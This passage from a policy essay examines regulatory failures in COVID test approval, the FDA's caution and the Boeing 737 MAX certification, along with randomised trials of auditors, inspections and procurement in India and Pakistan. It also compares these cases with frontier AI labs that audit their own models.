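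According to *Diagnostic Testing for the Novel Coronavirus*, the CDC also limited testing at first to a narrow group of people with known exposure. This was a natural way to ration a scarce test, but patients outside the group could not become confirmed cases, so the official count stayed low and the shortage looked tolerable. Doctors in California diagnosed one such patient late, and evidence soon emerged that the virus was spreading in several states.

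More bureaucracy, in the form of a single set of instructions and somebody with the authority to hold a shipment, would probably have prevented the failure of the test kit itself. The CDC had no written procedures for developing a test kit in an emergency. Its manufacturing laboratory normally avoided making viral material and test ingredients at the same time, to prevent contamination. But outside suppliers said they could not deliver viral material for at least two weeks, so the research laboratory, under pressure to hurry, insisted that the manufacturing laboratory make both. Staff took precautions, such as using separate rooms, but they worked from about four different versions of the quality checks, and the CDC shipped kits before finishing those checks. An FDA official who visited in late February blamed contamination. The CDC's own scientists concluded in 2021 that contamination had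 occurred and that the design might also have been flawed.

### Why a regulator may prefer delay

When a regulator approves a bad product, the people harmed can often be identified, and journalists can trace the harm to the official who signed the approval. Holding back a good product also does harm, but that harm is spread among people who mostly never learn that the product could have helped them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards delay, and so may a conscientious one who sees the harm from bad approvals more often than the harm from delay.

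An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that approving a faulty test does 100 units of harm and withholding a good test does 50. If *p* is the chance that the test is faulty, approval does 100*p* of harm on average and refusal does 50(1 − *p*). Approval is better when

100*p* < 50(1 − *p*), or *p* < 1/3

Now suppose that the agency feels only a tenth of the harm from delay, so that withholding a good test costs it 5 instead of 50. It will approve only when

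100*p* < 5(1 − *p*), or *p* < 5/105

which is just under 5 per cent. Such an agency would refuse a test with a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, although on average approval would do 10 units of harm and refusal 45. Nobody has to lie or break a rule for this to happen. The arithmetic is the same for a drug or an aircraft, and delay in regulating AI raises a related problem.

The right threshold also depends on which other tests are available. Withholding a good test does little harm if laboratories already have one, but may do a great deal if they have none. If the harm from withholding a good test rises to 200, approval is right whenever the chance of a fault is below two-thirds. The FDA's strictness was easier to defend on 4 February, when everyone expected the CDC's kit to work, than after 10 February, when the reports of failure began. The best criticism of the FDA is probably that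 it took 19 days to change its policy after the main assumption behind it no longer held.

It is less clear that the FDA was biased towards delay. In the week after the policy changed, seven laboratories notified it that they would start testing. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with the design or validation of theirs. The FDA later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests and found such problems in 82, or about two-thirds. An agency that gave full weight to the harm from delay might still have hesitated. But developers could correct many of these problems, and a poorly validated test may still give the right answer, so the share of tests that would have misled patients was presumably lower than two-thirds.

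### Carpenter and thalidomide

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the best-known account of the FDA's caution, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the agency's power depends heavily on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, politicians and patients. Drug companies accept costly demands from a fairly small agency because these audiences believe that it is competent and protects the public. A mistaken approval damages this belief and is hard to reverse, whereas the agency can end a delay at any time by approving the product. On this view, the FDA is cautious because it needs trust to protect the public, not because it is lazy or cowardly.

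The FDA owes much of its reputation to thalidomide. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe, in the United States. At the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, kept finding the evidence inadequate and asking for more, and the company complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it. It injured some 10,000 children worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors. In 1962 President Kennedy awarded Kelsey a medal, and Congress ended automatic approval, requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and the FDA to approve it explicitly.

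For more than a year, Kelsey must have looked to Merrell like a typical obstructive bureaucrat. She was partly lucky, because her main worry was nerve damage and she asked about pregnancy only later. But that luck is also the strongest argument for her approach, because it shows that an official who insists on good evidence can stop a danger nobody has thought of yet. A critic of the FDA has to explain how a faster system would have dealt with thalidomide.

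In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the diseases they treated had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. AIDS activists used this kind of public pressure when they surrounded the agency's headquarters in 1988. But in 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline for the FDA's decision had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. English hospitals also rushed to meet a four-hour target, but the hurried patients seem to have done better.

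The events of February 2020 fit his account fairly well, since the FDA changed course within days of press reports and the laboratories' letter. They also fit the simpler explanation that the FDA changed its policy once it learned that almost nobody was testing.

### The antibody tests

The FDA made the opposite mistake with antibody tests, which detect signs in the blood of a past infection and are not suitable for diagnosing a current one. On 16 March it allowed developers to sell them without authorisation if they validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and included certain information. The agency's reason was understandable. Its microbiology staff handle about 100 test applications in an ordinary year, but that spring they were receiving more than 100 a month, many of them poor. They wanted to concentrate on tests that could diagnose the sick, and expected antibody tests to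 be useful mainly for research.

By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed badly, and some were sold with false claims that they could diagnose an infection or that the FDA had approved them. Only 12 antibody tests had been through the agency's review by early May. The FDA then required commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten working days or stop distributing their tests. By November 2020 it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of those allowed on the market. The National Cancer Institute also checked tests in its laboratories for the FDA, which had found by early 2021 that two-thirds of the applications for those tests lacked adequate performance data. FDA officials have since conceded that the March policy "was flawed".

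Even a fairly accurate antibody test can mislead when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus. A test detects all 50 but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of the other 950, or about 48 people. Nearly half of the people who test positive have never had the virus, and some of them may stop taking precautions because they think they are immune.

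The antibody episode weakens the case for simply abolishing review in an emergency. It also casts some doubt on the idea that regulators notice the harm from bad approvals sooner than the harm from delay. The FDA took about a month to learn of the poor antibody tests, but only about two weeks after the first reports of faulty kits to learn how few public laboratories were testing. Two weeks is still a long time, because an epidemic can double in less than a week.

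The policy of 29 February was a compromise between the two extremes, because laboratories could start testing at once but had to submit their evidence soon afterwards. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had notified the FDA that they would test under it, but the FDA could not keep up with the evidence. *COVID-19* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 370 tests were in use in September 2021 while their applications were still waiting for the FDA. Officials told the auditors that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of such tests grew, yet the FDA did not start phasing out the policy until that November.

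### Reviews and the law since 2020

The inspector general's office advised the FDA to prepare application templates before the next emergency, set up formal channels to laboratories, and work with other agencies on a national testing strategy. The FDA agreed. Templates had helped inexperienced developers in 2020, but the agency had revised one of them six times by the end of May, and some applicants had to repeat experiments to meet the new requirements.

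The office recommended that the CDC have written procedures for developing test kits, a way to find staff and laboratory space quickly, and one system for controlling documents. The CDC described what it was already doing, without accepting or rejecting the advice. In 2022 it had finalised its emergency response framework, which was still a draft when the pandemic began, and added an annex on managing laboratories.

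GAO wanted the FDA to decide in advance when it would start and stop allowing unauthorised tests. The FDA responded three years later in *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025). It plans to consider how urgent the need for tests is, the benefits and risks of using unreviewed tests, whether authorised alternatives exist, and what could limit the damage from false results. These are the right considerations, and the third would have counted against the FDA's policy by mid-February 2020. But the guidance is not binding and sets no number or date that would force a decision. The FDA has also finalised advice on how to validate tests in an emergency and has reduced the number of analyses it asks for, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*.

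The government has had more trouble deciding who should regulate laboratories' own tests. In August 2020 HHS announced that laboratories did not need the FDA's permission to offer them. That October the FDA stopped issuing emergency authorisations for these tests. Citeline's *FDA Stops Granting EUAs For Lab Developed Tests* explained that this left their makers without the legal protection an authorisation gives. HHS reversed its position in 2021. The Congressional Research Service (2025) recounts that Congress considered giving the FDA explicit authority but did not, and that the agency then acted alone. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought most laboratory-developed tests under its device regulations over four years.

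The FDA argued that many of these tests had become complex products with a national market, and that errors could lead to missed diagnoses or the wrong treatment. It put the cost at between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over twenty years, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute. Robert Califf, then its commissioner, said the agency could not "stand by" while Americans relied on tests without assurance that they worked. Opponents told Healthcare Dive that improving the existing law on laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), made more sense than creating a second system of regulation.

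On 31 March 2025 a federal court struck down the FDA's 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that the text, structure and history of the law "foreclosed" the FDA's claim to regulate these tests as medical devices. The FDA restored the old wording of its regulations that September. The court did not rule on the events of 2020, but if its reasoning is correct, the FDA probably had no power in February 2020 to stop a hospital from using its own coronavirus test, and the laboratories that waited for permission did not need it. In another epidemic, laboratories may be able to start testing sooner, but with less protection against inaccurate tests like some of the antibody tests of 2020.

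CLIA may change too. In 2026 the agency that administers it asked for comments on its regulations. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents laboratory professionals, replied that it supported the CLIA standards but wanted laboratories to remain free to develop new tests quickly. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, the pathologist Kaitlin Sundling (2026) warned that a proposal to loosen the regulations was likely to follow. She pointed out that Congress had passed the law after negligent laboratories harmed patients in the 1970s and 1980s, with missed diagnoses on cervical smears a particular concern.

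## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long dealt with a shortage of reviewers by letting manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on this arrangement when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By the end of March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from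 the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found many of the same faults in the certification process.

### Why the FAA lets Boeing check Boeing

In delegated certification, a regulator lets a firm's own employees check the firm's compliance on the regulator's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 "authorised representatives" did this work for the FAA while Boeing paid and supervised them.

The arrangement has obvious advantages. A company's engineers know its designs better than any outsider, the FAA has too few specialists to examine every part, and manufacturers would otherwise wait much longer for approval. The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years, and most other aviation authorities also delegate. US airlines also had an excellent safety record, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation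 does not in itself make flying less safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

The FAA became less involved after 2005, when it created a new form of delegation. Until then, it had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact there. Under the new system, Boeing chose and managed its own representatives, and its managers passed information between them and the FAA. This saved the FAA's specialists from many enquiries, but representatives could contact them directly only to clarify technical points about how to show compliance. The international team recommended making the process "less cumbersome and bureaucratic" so that people could talk to each other.

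The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and they had to oversee the 1,500 representatives while doing certification work of their own.

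### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a new fuel-efficient airliner. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. This was cheaper, and airlines could hope to avoid retraining their pilots in simulators. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show only that the changed parts of the aircraft, and the parts they affected, met the applicable standards.

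With the new engines, the nose tended to rise in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots rarely make. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when one sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow and another measured strong acceleration.

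Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed near a stall. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to these conditions and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A slow aircraft does not produce the strong acceleration of a steep turn, so Boeing stopped requiring that acceleration for MCAS to activate. MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate again after the pilot had counteracted it.

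This seemed acceptable because Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". Certification rules allow a failure to be more frequent if its effects are milder. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. For a fleet of 300 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, these limits equal about eleven failures a year and one in 900 years, respectively.

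The milder rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance assumed they would respond to such a fault within four seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018 mentioned this test. At least four authorised representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

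Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the system's good record on a military tanker as evidence that it was safe. The tanker's version compared two sensors, so its record was weak evidence for the MAX's version, which used one.

### Approval without a review of the whole

After redesigning MCAS in 2016, Boeing did not re-evaluate it or repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. His explanation illustrates Thompson's problem of many hands. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

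Some employees asked the right questions. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS repeatedly counteracted the pilot's inputs, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Boeing reviewed the matter, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The representative's concerns never reached the FAA.

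The FAA's own offices knew different things about the redesign:

| FAA office | Its job | What it knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's authorised staff | Did not know. It had delegated MCAS to Boeing, which did not update the certification plans |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding what training pilots needed | Did not know. It let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
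| Test pilots in the Aircraft Certification Office | Checking how the aircraft handled | Knew, because the change affected their tests, but did not tell the other offices |

This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, and most of the individual approvals were defensible. The training office, for example, had approved leaving out MCAS, which it thought worked only in manoeuvres airline pilots would never fly. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function, and they were so fragmented that it was hard to judge whether the system complied.

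### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

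The FAA told airlines which emergency procedure to use. An internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, yet the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

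A safe design should not depend on an unusually good pilot recognising a system that the manual does not mention. Critics of the airlines cited poor maintenance and inexperienced pilots. Lion Air did have a bad safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair, but the captain of the Lion Air flight had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

### Compliant and unsafe

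After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still ended up with "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

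People can write rules only for dangers they foresee. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the Changed Product Rule worked well for separate changes but not for their combined effects. The assumption about pilots' reactions came from the FAA's own guidance, so an inspector who compared Boeing's paperwork with that guidance would have found nothing wrong. In 2016, the representative's colleagues at Boeing answered his question about danger by talking about requirements, which is an example of goal displacement.

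Calling the MAX "compliant" is probably too generous, however. The international team asked the FAA to look again at whether it met three regulations. Most of the roughly 200 aircraft Boeing delivered before the first crash also had a faulty light that was meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The safety regulations did not require the light, but it was part of the approved design, so aircraft without a working one did not conform to their certificate. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, and an authorised representative agreed to this plan.

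The international team wanted the FAA to assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew, and to favour designs that remove a hazard over designs that rely on pilots to deal with it. Both proposals could be written into rules, and either might well have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. They are better than letting officials reject any aircraft that made them uneasy. With that much discretion, manufacturers could not predict what would pass, and companies with good connections might get easier treatment.

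### Pressure on the people who checked

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not regard pressure as a significant problem.

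FAA employees had complaints too. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One wrote that dealing with Boeing felt like bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so, particularly just after two crashes. Yet 69 per cent of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, so their answers were not uniformly negative.

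FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. They did so over protecting the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from a broken engine might cut, and over lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. These cases support the charge that managers deferred to Boeing, but neither explains the crashes, because managers could not have overruled specialists about the MCAS redesign if the specialists had never heard of it.

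### Concealment and the criminal case

The main alternative explanation is that Boeing employees broke the rules by hiding what they knew. Boeing had a motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing later wrote to the committee that the participants had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but it left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

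On 30 March 2016, hours after Teal and Leverkuhn had approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two events. That November, Forkner found in a simulator that MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but he did not correct what he had told the FAA.

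In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training office. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and prosecutors deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The prosecutors said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Forkner, of fraud in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat.

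The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department made a new agreement with Boeing that avoided a conviction. The same judge dismissed the charge that November, although he thought the new agreement did not hold Boeing properly to account. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to intervene.

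The deception mattered because the training office might have demanded better training if it had known the truth. But it does not explain why Boeing's chief engineer was ignorant of the design, or why FAA test pilots who knew of the redesign did not tell their colleagues. The committee conceded that the representatives did not always violate FAA rules or guidance by staying silent. Boeing's conduct after the crashes, however, makes a purely bureaucratic explanation harder to accept. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.

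### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each authorised representative, and it may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The law also protects representatives from interference by their employer and lets them talk directly to FAA staff.

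These provisions closely match the failures, but carrying them out took longer. The inspector general's audit found that Boeing's representatives were still not independent enough. In response, the chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Peter DeFazio, promised in February 2021 to push the FAA to implement the law without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021) reported that the FAA was also still short of engineers. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

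In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery and gave the job to its own inspectors. It did the same for the 787 in 2022. But Boeing kept its wider authority to check designs, which the FAA renewed in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and had put it back without four bolts. There was no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the work. Unlike the MCAS crashes, this accident resulted from a manufacturing failure. The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. Weeks later, a group of experts that Congress had required in the 2020 law reported that Boeing's managers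 could still retaliate against authorised representatives, for instance through their pay.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off an aircraft the representative had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. That month the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates for the MAX and the 787, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. It had already renewed Boeing's wider authority for three more years. The FAA said that sharing the work would free its inspectors to watch the production line. That argument is reasonable, and it is much the same one that originally justified delegation.

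### Labs that test their own models

Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement with frontier AI labs, which mostly write their own safety policies, run the evaluations and decide what to do about the results. They point out that the people best able to assess an advanced model usually work for the company that built it. This is a more severe form of the FAA's staffing problem. They recommend written answers to safety objections and outside evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the labs.

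The comparison is useful, but it makes the labs look subject to more outside control than they are. Boeing's representatives applied public regulations on behalf of an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft. A lab that sets its own thresholds and tests its own model is not acting on behalf of any such agency. Barkett and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks. Some were worried, but others looked at the same behaviour and sincerely thought it was not a safety problem. A lab could make the same mistake in good faith.

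*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check labs' safety claims using confidential information. These auditors would interview staff and examine the internal workings of models, training processes, and records of the company's decisions and use of computing power. They would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

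Since audits differ in how much they can prove, the proposal grades them into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

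Under the proposal, each audit would state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held. If Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had worked this way, it would have lapsed when Boeing redesigned the system in 2016. An auditor with access to internal documents might also have found the ten-second test, which appeared in at least six of them.

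But access alone would not be enough. The FAA had far more legal power over Boeing than any private auditor would have over a lab, and it still learned too little, partly because it had so few engineers to check the work. When the inspector general examined the FAA's oversight of delegated work in 2015, he found that it often caught paperwork errors rather than problems that could endanger an aircraft. AI audits could easily have the same weakness. Auditors need to finish on time and labs want to pass, so both may come to prefer questions with clear-cut answers. The result would be symbolic compliance, in which a company carries out a required procedure without reducing the risk. Kroll and colleagues think this has already happened, and describe model-focused audits as rituals that nobody has shown to improve safety.

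Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own tests, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for labs to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways of paying auditors, an idea that researchers have tested in a randomised trial in India. They propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Such a body could punish careless work, but it would have to compete with labs and auditors to hire experts.

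## Randomised experiments on rules, auditors and shared responsibility

The inquiries into Challenger, Robodebt and the 737 MAX began with a failure and worked backwards. They could show which approvals had gone wrong, but not how often the same kind of approval works elsewhere, or whether another arrangement would have done better. Comparing English hospitals with Welsh and Scottish ones came closer to answering that last question, though the countries differed in more than their targets. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people or firms to different rules. If there are enough of them, the groups should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably the effect of the rule.

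Governments rarely let economists run randomised experiments on officials, but authorities in India and Pakistan have. Brundage and colleagues had one of the Indian trials in mind when they proposed new ways of paying AI auditors.

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing, and gave it sensible safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

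*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm, and about half of them kept the existing audit system. To check how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at some of these plants. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants under the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, and 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 59 per cent of readings over the limit and only 19 per cent in that narrow band. A spike like the one in the auditors' figures had exposed misreporting by the English ambulance trusts. Across all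 pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The audits were symbolic compliance. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review. Industry had gone to court, without success, to have the audit requirement abolished because the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

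At the other half of the plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

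Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The rules therefore seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters. Auditors under the new rules were still not completely honest. They put 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 per cent.

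Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

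Because the changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show which of them produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and spot checks alone would leave factories free to look for a lenient auditor. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether making auditors independent would have been enough without the spot checks.

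The trial shows that a compulsory audit, with qualified auditors and severe penalties on paper, can be nearly worthless when the audited firm picks and pays the auditor. Boeing's authorised staff, whom Boeing paid and managed, were in a similar position. The researchers estimated that the remedy cost about $1,300 a plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, though they called these numbers "far from definitive".

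### More inspections, chosen at random

While this trial was running, the same researchers tested the more obvious remedy of inspecting factories more often. The regulator was inspecting many plants less often than Gujarat's rules required. The trial covered 960 plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments. In their paper of the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) explain that they doubled the rate of inspection at some of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

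Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations. But compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting five times the permitted level.

The likely reason is that the inspectors already had some idea where to look. When they could choose, they visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the 2014 version, they calculated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection, because it was less likely to catch an extreme polluter. Both figures come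 from a model of how plants and the regulator behave, fitted to the data, so they are less certain than the trial's direct results.

The inspectors had been neglecting a rule, but enforcing it achieved little. A manager who looked only at the number of visits would have concluded that enforcing it had achieved a lot. Still, the inspectors' judgement was far from perfect. The regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers expected better monitoring to reduce emissions further.

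Random checks worked well on auditors and badly on factories, probably because the checks had different purposes. The engineers' visits were meant to make every false report risky, so it helped that auditors could not predict them. The regulator's inspections were meant to find the few plants worth punishing, and experience is a better way to find those than random selection.

### Purchasing officers in Pakistan

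Discretion is harder to defend for an official who spends public money than for a pollution inspector, because the official may steal the money. Most governments therefore require someone else to approve purchases. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat ran an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, to test whether this protects the public. They worked with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought supplies such as paper and printer ink for government offices. An officer normally had to send the documents for a purchase to the accountant general's office, which could ask for more documents before it approved payment.

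The researchers divided the officers at random into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including some cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the approvers could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third group got both, and the last got neither.

The researchers recorded the exact features of each item, such as a pen, so that they could tell a lower price from lower quality. Autonomy alone cut prices by 9 per cent without reducing quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average.

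The effect of each change depended heavily on the approvers. Some approved purchases throughout the year, while others held many back until the end of the financial year, when officers were about to lose any money they had not spent. Autonomy saved the most money where approvers tended to delay. Bonuses worked only where approvers were usually prompt, presumably because an officer can do little to get a lower price if somebody else controls when the vendor gets paid. A slow approver may be overworked or careful rather than corrupt. But neither prices nor quality got worse when officers could avoid the delays, which suggests that the delays were not protecting the public.

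VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase are in many places "probably doing more harm than good", and recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. But it warns that permanent autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, which a short trial with existing officers could not reveal. Checking afterwards is also unusually easy for paper and ink, because an auditor can find out what they should have cost.

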